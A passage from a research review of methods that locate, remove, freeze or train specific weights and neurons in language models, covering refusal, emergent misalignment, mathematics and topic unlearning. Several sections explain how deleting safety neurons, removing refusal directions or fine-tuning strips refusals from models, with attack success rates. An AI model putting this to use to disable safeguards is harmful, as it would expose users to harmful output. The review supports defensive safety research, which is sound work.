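Orgad and colleagues count detection in the smaller Qwen model as a success, but the model may have lost its tendency to say "yes" and kept its ability to recognise harm. After the removal, when asked whether a request was harmful, it answered "no" for essentially every request, harmful or harmless. Its average on the six benchmarks, one of which consists of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51, a loss of more than half its accuracy above chance.

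Removing harmful answers partly damaged the models' understanding of harm. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the smaller Qwen model refused 99% of the time, up from 1%, and Llama refused every time, up from half the time. Both models did explain when given the opening words of an explanation, but the quality of their explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

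Removing refusal also had side effects. When Orgad and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' method on the smaller Qwen model, its explanations stayed fairly fluent but often made no sense. One explanation was that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

Removing the weights for harmful answers did the clearest damage to ordinary use on harmless questions about financial advice. Llama refused 70.1% of these questions, up from 2.3%, and the share that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the smaller one apologised in 73.0% of its replies and the larger one in 45.9%, usually before answering. Neither had apologised before the weights were removed. Standard benchmarks contain few such questions, so a trade-off curve based on TriviaQA would not show this loss.

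### Emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, a behaviour the model had not yet acquired. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, a model trained on reckless financial advice might suggest street racing to a user who says they are bored.

The experiment covered bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each area, the team fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it respond to 1,000 other prompts. They used those responses to score weights in the original model, removed the isolated set of weights, and fine-tuned the reduced model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted a reply to one of eight open-ended questions as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the area of the training data.

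The removal reduced emergent misalignment in every model and area. In most cases, removing weights found from one area also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. Removing random weights did not reduce it, and removing the weights for harmful answers did so only occasionally and by a smaller amount. Emergent misalignment and harmful answers therefore seem to depend largely on different components.

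The reduced models still learned the narrow behaviour, giving bad advice on prompts from the training area about as strongly as fine-tuned models with all their weights. Removing the weights therefore separated learning the narrow behaviour from generalising it, a finer distinction than the one between safety and general ability. However, removing the extreme-sports weights from the smaller Qwen model noticeably reduced its coding ability. Some of the benefit may also come from the team choosing the set sizes that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment.

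### Mathematical reasoning

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested the same subtraction on mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. They scored weights with Wanda on GSM8K and again on a reference set, either RACE (a reading comprehension test) or MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). They used the same cut-off for both lists and studied five models with one to eight billion weights.

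Removing the whole target set destroyed every tested ability. Removing only the isolated set also destroyed performance on GSM8K, but it reduced reading and knowledge scores only about as much as removing the same number of random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, with a 15% cut-off, the isolated set was 1.51% or 1.84% of the model, depending on the reference set. More than four-fifths of the weights that ranked high for mathematics therefore also ranked high for the reference data.

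Removing the isolated weights also lowered performance on other mathematical tests, so they are not specific to GSM8K. With at least 100 samples, two searches agreed on about 95% of the isolated weights, although both drew their samples from the same datasets. Multiplying the isolated weights by a factor slightly above 1 raised GSM8K scores by 4% to 17%.

For each model, Christ and colleagues reported only the cut-off that gave the best result. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, repeated the method in four languages on two of the same Llama models and on Qwen3 4B, and published results for every cut-off. They also removed the quantitative subjects from MMLU, because those subjects would have protected some of the weights for mathematics. The table gives their English results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is calculated from their figures,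 using 0.25 as the score for guessing.

| Cut-off for both lists | GSM8K accuracy lost | MMLU accuracy lost | Above-chance MMLU accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 6.6% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 94% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 8.1% | 13% |
| 10% | 98% | 17.1% | 27% |

The model loses most of its mathematical ability and about a tenth of its above-chance MMLU accuracy. Raising the cut-off beyond 1% further reduces MMLU accuracy without removing more mathematical ability. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, but with larger MMLU losses. A 0.1% cut-off removed 80% of its GSM8K accuracy and 17% of its above-chance MMLU accuracy, and a 5% cut-off increased the MMLU loss to 61%.

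Shomali and colleagues also removed random portions of the isolated sets. The loss grew roughly in proportion to the share removed, so the effect comes from the whole set rather than a few weights.

It is less certain that the isolated ability is mathematics. GSM8K requires a model to write out several steps of reasoning, while MMLU and RACE are multiple-choice tests, so a model that lost the ability to write a long chain of steps would show much the same pattern. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one attention head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5 to 1.3 and its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. Without that head, the model also scored zero on a test of writing code and lost more than half its score on a test of everyday common sense, so the head affects more than mathematics, which the GSM8K and MMLU scores alone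 would not have shown.

Christ and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for their sets, because the damage extended to a multiple-choice mathematics test and largely spared several tests of common sense. Format still influences the scores. When Shomali and colleagues removed about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, its GSM8K score rose by 19% under a scorer that requires a fixed phrase before the answer, but by only 5% under one that accepts any number in the reply. The removal mostly made the model follow the format of the examples in its prompt.

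*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) cites work by Schapiro and colleagues that uses this kind of set difference to change creative behaviour. *SCALPEL* (2026) instead trained small edits to the weight matrices of Llama 3.2 1B to remove each of 24 abilities. Removing translation cut accuracy on that task from 82.5% to 57.5% and left perplexity on ordinary text unchanged at about 11. Removing language generation cut accuracy by a similar amount but raised perplexity to 51. Abilities that most other tasks rely on are the hardest to remove on their own.

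### What decides separability

How easily two abilities can be separated depends heavily on how closely they are related. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate writing Python from writing code in general than to separate writing code from ordinary text. The model also matters, because the same pair of abilities separates well in some models and badly in others.

Orgad and colleagues think the main cause is alignment, the training that teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. They compared models before and after this training, including successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers release checkpoints from each stage. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness for a loss of at most 0.05 in TriviaQA accuracy. They tested models with refusal removed only after instruction training.

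| Model | Prefilling | Prefilling, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 47.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, pretrained | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, aligned | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B, trained on instructions only | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| after mid-training | 46.4% | – |
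| after training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| after imitating example replies | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

With prefilling alone, the OLMo figures rise at every stage. But a reduction in this column can mean either that the removal damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers or that it made the model more likely to break off and refuse. Removing refusal as well rules out the second explanation, and the figures then change sharply between imitation training and preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. After imitation alone, much of the apparent separability came from refusal. Mistral, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, shows the same weakness.

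Orgad and colleagues infer that training first installs a refusal gate, and that further training then concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights. The contrast between Llama's two versions fits this account. If anything, the fixed budget of a 0.05 loss in TriviaQA accuracy understates such contrasts, because pretrained models usually start with lower accuracy and so lose a larger share of their ability.

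The evidence is still correlational, because each OLMo checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before, and there is only one such sequence. Preference training might matter because of its method, its data or its length. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would need a controlled experiment.

They also report a correlation of 0.656 between the reduction in harmfulness and the increase in refusals after a removal. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, since a refusal gets a harmfulness score of zero. The plot also has fewer independent cases than points, because each of the 14 models appears three times, once for each utility budget.

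The pretrained Qwen models look like an exception, since they separated about as well as the aligned ones. Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data already contained examples of refusal. Before any weights were removed, the 14-billion-parameter version refused or gave a warning in 48% of its replies, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 40%. But OLMo did so in 45% of its replies after mid-training and separated poorly, so a tendency to refuse is not enough for good separation. The Qwen models differed in that removing weights made them refuse much more, whereas it made OLMo at that stage refuse less. Nobody tested whether the pretrained Qwen models would still separate well if refusal were removed from them first.

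Model size also seems to matter, at least up to a point. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models under prefilling, the 1.5-billion-weight version showed no separation, the 7-billion version separated but lost considerable utility, and the 14- and 32-billion versions separated best. The improvement may not continue beyond 14 billion weights. With refusal removed, the reduction within the 0.05 budget was 95.2% at 14 billion and 90.8% at 32 billion, and the larger model also did much worse on held-out requests.

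Safety training is not a general requirement for separability, since Christ and colleagues got similar results for mathematics with Phi-1.5, a model that had only been pretrained. Alignment may still make harmful answers separable, but other abilities can become separable in other ways. The most direct test of alignment's role would be to train several copies of one pretrained checkpoint for the same length of time, with and without refusals in the data and with and without preference training, then compare their whole trade-off curves.

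## Freezing or tuning isolated components, and training models to keep them apart

If an isolated set were the only part of a model that could produce refusals, developers could protect refusals by freezing that set, leaving its weights unchanged while later training adjusts the rest. Wei and colleagues tried this on the smaller Llama 2 model, and it mostly failed.

They froze the weights with the highest importance scores for refusal, then fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The attack success rate was zero before fine-tuning, and the table gives the rate afterwards.

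| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

After 10 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved the attack success rate. After 100 examples, it lowered the rate by five points, which could be due to chance with only 100 test prompts.

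Freezing about a tenth of the weights made no difference. Wei and colleagues took these weights from the top of the refusal ranking, without subtracting a reference set. Their best isolated sets came from roughly the top 5% of that ranking, so the frozen weights almost certainly included the whole isolated set.

Even the benefit after 10 examples may depend little on which weights were frozen, because fixing two-thirds of a model's weights limits how much it can change in any direction. Freezing a random two-thirds would show how much the choice of weights mattered.

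### How training gets round frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. This could happen in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose a frozen neuron adds 3 along the refusal direction whenever a request is harmful, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 2. Fine-tuning can change an unfrozen neuron in a later layer so that it subtracts 2 along the same direction. The total is then 1 and the model complies, even though the frozen neuron still adds 3.

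Freezing fixes a component's weights but not its activation. Training can also change earlier layers so that the frozen neuron receives a different input and stays inactive. Everyday instructions contain no harmful requests, so nothing in the training data discourages either change.

### Studies in which protection helped

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, had more success by freezing whole neurons. They scored each neuron by how much its activation varies across a set of prompts, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They scored the neurons once for refusals and once for general instructions, put the scores on a common scale within each layer, and sorted the neurons into four groups. Their method subtracts one score from the other instead of taking the difference between two sets of neurons.

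The table shows the groups in Llama 2 and the effect of removing three of them. The attack success rates were measured without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Group | How they selected it | Share of neurons | Accuracy after removal | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | – | 58.3% | 18% |
| Safety only | Refusal score most above general score | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
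| Utility only | General score most above refusal score | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Neither | Lowest sum of scores | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |
| Both | All other neurons | 70.6% | – | – |

Removing the safety-only group reduced above-chance accuracy by about 7%, compared with 34% for Wei and colleagues' most thorough removal on the same six benchmarks. But it also left more refusals intact, with the attack success rate reaching only 19% when a system prompt was used. The group that supposedly serves both behaviours is whatever remains after the other three groups are taken out, so belonging to it is weak evidence that a neuron serves both.

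Li and Kim then fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly, a collection of instructions from Databricks, and sorted the neurons again. More than half of the safety-only neurons had moved to the "both" group, and some neurons from the "both" group had moved to the utility-only group. They conclude that a model learns new tasks partly by converting neurons that used to serve safety. Some of this movement may be noise near the cut-offs. Sorting the same model's neurons with two different samples of prompts would show how much movement to expect without training.

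To stop the conversion, they froze the safety-only neurons and the highest-ranked part of the "both" group, together about 7.5% of all neurons. In a second version they froze all of both groups, about 72% of the neurons in Llama 2. They also trained the frozen models for twice as long, so that these fitted the new data at least as well as the unfrozen ones. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, as judged by a safety classifier. The last column is calculated from their figures.

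| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Partial freeze | Both groups frozen | Share of the rise that freezing both prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% | 66% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 49% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% | 13% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% | 33% |
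| Mistral, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 35% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 80.3% | 28% |

Freezing helped in every case but never prevented more than two-thirds of the damage. The Llama 3 results may understate how well the method works, because limited computing power restricted freezing to the first 12 of the model's 32 layers.

### Whether the freezing results conflict

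Li and Kim say their method is far more robust than the earlier one. Wei and colleagues' model lost its refusals after training on 50 Alpaca examples, while Li and Kim's kept most of its refusals after training on all 52,000. They attribute the difference to choosing neurons rather than single weights, and speculate that the neuron is the basic unit of safety in a language model.

However, the two teams' models differed just as much with nothing frozen. Training on 100 examples raised Wei and colleagues' attack success rate to 94%, while training on the full collection raised Li and Kim's to only 5.3% on AdvBench, also measured by phrase matching. Freezing therefore had much less damage to prevent in Li and Kim's experiment. Both teams started from the same Llama 2 model and used the same collection, so the gap probably comes from training settings such as the learning rate.

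The two studies' results look more alike when each is compared with its own unprotected model. In Wei and colleagues' study, freezing 67% of the weights prevented 57% of the rise after training on 10 examples, close to Li and Kim's 66% and 49% for Llama 2. The benefit almost vanished when Wei and colleagues trained on more examples, so freezing seems to slow the loss of refusals without preventing it.

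Results differ on whether freezing a small part of the model helps. Freezing a tenth of the weights had no effect in Wei and colleagues' study, even after 10 training examples, but freezing 7.5% of the neurons prevented about 40% of the rise in Li and Kim's Llama 2. Neurons may be the better unit to freeze, or a small freeze may work only against mild training. To find out, researchers would need to freeze weights and neurons under the same training settings, with random sets of equal size as controls.

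Li and Kim use a different control, LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. On Alpaca, 25.2% of the LoRA model's replies received the highest harm rating, compared with 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5% with both groups frozen. Updating fewer weights is therefore not enough to preserve safety. But LoRA's added weights change the output of every matrix they are attached to, so this comparison can't replace a control that freezes random neurons.

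Zhao and colleagues strengthened refusal before fine-tuning instead of freezing components during it. They trained only a model's safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. In a second version, they first subtracted from that set the neurons that also ranked as important for Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Preparation before GSM8K training | Llama 2, attack success rate | Mistral, attack success rate |
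|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 79% |
| Trained all safety neurons | 38% | 72% |
| Trained only those not shared with general text | 26% | 41% |

Subtraction is useful here, because training fewer neurons protected the models better than training all of them. The models also learned the mathematics about as well as they did without the preparation. Zhao and colleagues explain that later training alters the neurons a model uses for general language, so refusals that depend on other neurons are more likely to survive. They attribute the remaining harm to a shortage of safety neurons outside the overlap.

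### Tuning and restoring isolated components

Training only selected components can also make a model safer. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used set difference on three models that accept images and text. In each layer, they took the top 3% of MLP neurons for harmful requests in ten languages and subtracted those that also ranked high for harmless requests. They then trained the models to respond safely, updating only the weights that feed into the isolated neurons, which make up less than 0.03% of the total.

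They ran two experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B with random neurons as a control. The table gives separate attack success rates for requests with the harm mainly in the image and requests with the harm mainly in the text.

| Change to the model | Harm mainly in image | Harm mainly in text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Switched off random neurons | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Switched off isolated neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% |
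| Trained random neurons | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Trained isolated neurons | 6.2% | 5.5% |

As a control, Shi and colleagues trained random neurons, which achieved 94% of the improvement for images and 87% for text. This suggests that the isolated neurons are replaceable as targets for training, although the paper calls them irreplaceable. Most of the gain came from the safety data, and the choice of neurons added one or two points.

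Switching off random neurons had little effect, so the isolated neurons matter to the refusals the model already produces. But the model could learn to refuse almost as well using other neurons. This fits the bypass explanation for Wei and colleagues' result, because if many parts of a network can learn to produce refusals, many can probably learn to suppress them too.

Targeted training may still have fewer side effects. In LLaVA, one of the three models, ordinary LoRA training cut the score on a test of general image understanding from 47.1 to 30.0, while targeted training raised it to 51.0. In Qwen, neither method did harm. LoRA updated nearly four times as many weights, so the difference in LLaVA could come from how many weights each method updated or from where those weights are.

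*NeST* (2026) also trains only selected safety neurons, using refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. It stores the list of neurons separately so developers can use it to strengthen later fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, repair a model after fine-tuning, with no further training. They begin with two versions of the model, one trained to imitate safe replies (with weights $W_0$) and a safer one that has also had preference training ($W_a$). They build a reference model by continuing in the direction from the first to the second:

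$$W_{\text{ref}} = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0),$$

where β sets how far to go. They find the weights most important to safety in the reference model, check how far the same weights have drifted in the fine-tuned model, and copy the reference values into the layers that have drifted most.

They tested this on Llama 3 models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, using data in which 1% to 30% of the examples were harmful. The repair cut the average share of harmful replies from 61.1% to 22.8% and left accuracy on the reviews at about 95%. The reference model is meant to be safer than the original, so some of this improvement may be safety that the original never had. The repair was less effective when the model's original safety training had used only imitation, lowering harmful replies from 53.3% to 46.6%.

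### Training a model to keep abilities apart

All of these methods search a trained model for a separation that nobody designed. Ordinary alignment training may produce some separation, but developers can also create it by deciding before training which weights will learn from which data.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the signals that a network learns from. If *a* is a neuron's activation, the next layer receives

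$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals *a*, so the model's output does not change. When *m* is 1, the neuron learns from the current token as usual. When *m* is 0, it contributes to the prediction but does not learn from it. By setting *m* to 0 for most neurons whenever the text concerns a chosen topic, developers can direct what the model learns about that topic into the few neurons that remain. After training, they delete those neurons.

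The labels do not have to be complete. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the token vectors, that coordinate also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Neurons that have learned a topic from labelled text also help to predict unlabelled text about it, so the other neurons have less to learn. In a small model trained on children's stories, routing therefore removed a topic more thoroughly than data filtering did whenever some stories lacked labels.

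In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the chosen region raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). The separation appeared only after a short repair on general text. Even after retraining on two virology examples, the loss on virology was then 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. The model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology and 3% less on general text, so it was weaker on virology but had not forgotten it. Cloud and colleagues also report that routing lowers general performance in proportion to the amount of data routed, and that the results are sensitive to the settings.

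*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The method reserves a small part of every layer for the topic to be removed and divides the training text into three kinds.

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | All other weights |
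| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero during training on other topics teaches the model to work without them, which should reduce the damage when developers delete them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. With these parts removed, the model predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data at any given level of general performance. The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 350 steps of further training to return to normal performance on biology, as many as a model trained on data with biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science filtered out. A model made to forget biology after training needed only 50.

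Training this way took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. In a separate test on a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The weights not set aside for Spanish learned as much Spanish as a normal model would from about one million tokens. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

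Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to models with up to five billion weights. They added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can then switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. One training run replaces the five that data filtering would need, and the results were close to those of filtering at every size tested. Having a subject's data also made more difference in larger models.

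After a module is switched off, the model still has some knowledge of its subject, which it can pick up from other text. In a test on children's stories, a model without the module for one topic predicted stories about that topic as well as a standard model that was 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen those stories did slightly better, matching a standard model that was 65% of the way through.

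These studies separate topics, which developers can label in text. Separating behaviours may be harder, and there is little evidence about it. Cloud and colleagues did it in a simple game on a five-by-five grid. They trained an agent to reach two kinds of square, then disabled the part of it responsible for reaching one kind.

### When easy isolation is a weakness

Developers who can isolate a dangerous ability can delete it before releasing the model, and anyone who wants it back has to train it in again. But an attacker who has the weights and can isolate a safeguard can delete that too. Wei and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that developers make safety components hard to isolate.

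Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, train models to do without their original safety neurons. They identify these neurons and switch them off gradually, starting with the most influential, while they keep training the model to prefer safe replies. By the end, all of these neurons are off, so any refusals must come from elsewhere in the network. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also suppresses safety neurons during training, and searches for them again at regular intervals in case refusal has become concentrated in new ones.

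Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Attacks that delete safety neurons had little success against the trained models, even when they deleted three times as many neurons as they had needed before this training. Removing the refusal direction also became much less effective. Extra safety training alone does not seem to explain this, because models with other fine-tuned defences remained vulnerable to deletion.

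The approach works because a network can learn to refuse using many different neurons, which is probably also why freezing fails. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks from their threat model, so their results don't show whether refusal that is spread across more neurons would survive fine-tuning on Wei and colleagues' 100 examples.

Protection against deletion and protection against fine-tuning may require opposite designs. Wei and colleagues suggest integrating safety with general ability, so that deleting one damages the other. But Zhao and colleagues got their best protection against fine-tuning by keeping refusal away from the neurons that serve general language. Spreading refusal over many neurons that general ability does not use might protect against both, but most models seem to have few such neurons.

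Developers also cannot simply block the directions in which harmful training moves the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful training moves the weights in much the same directions.
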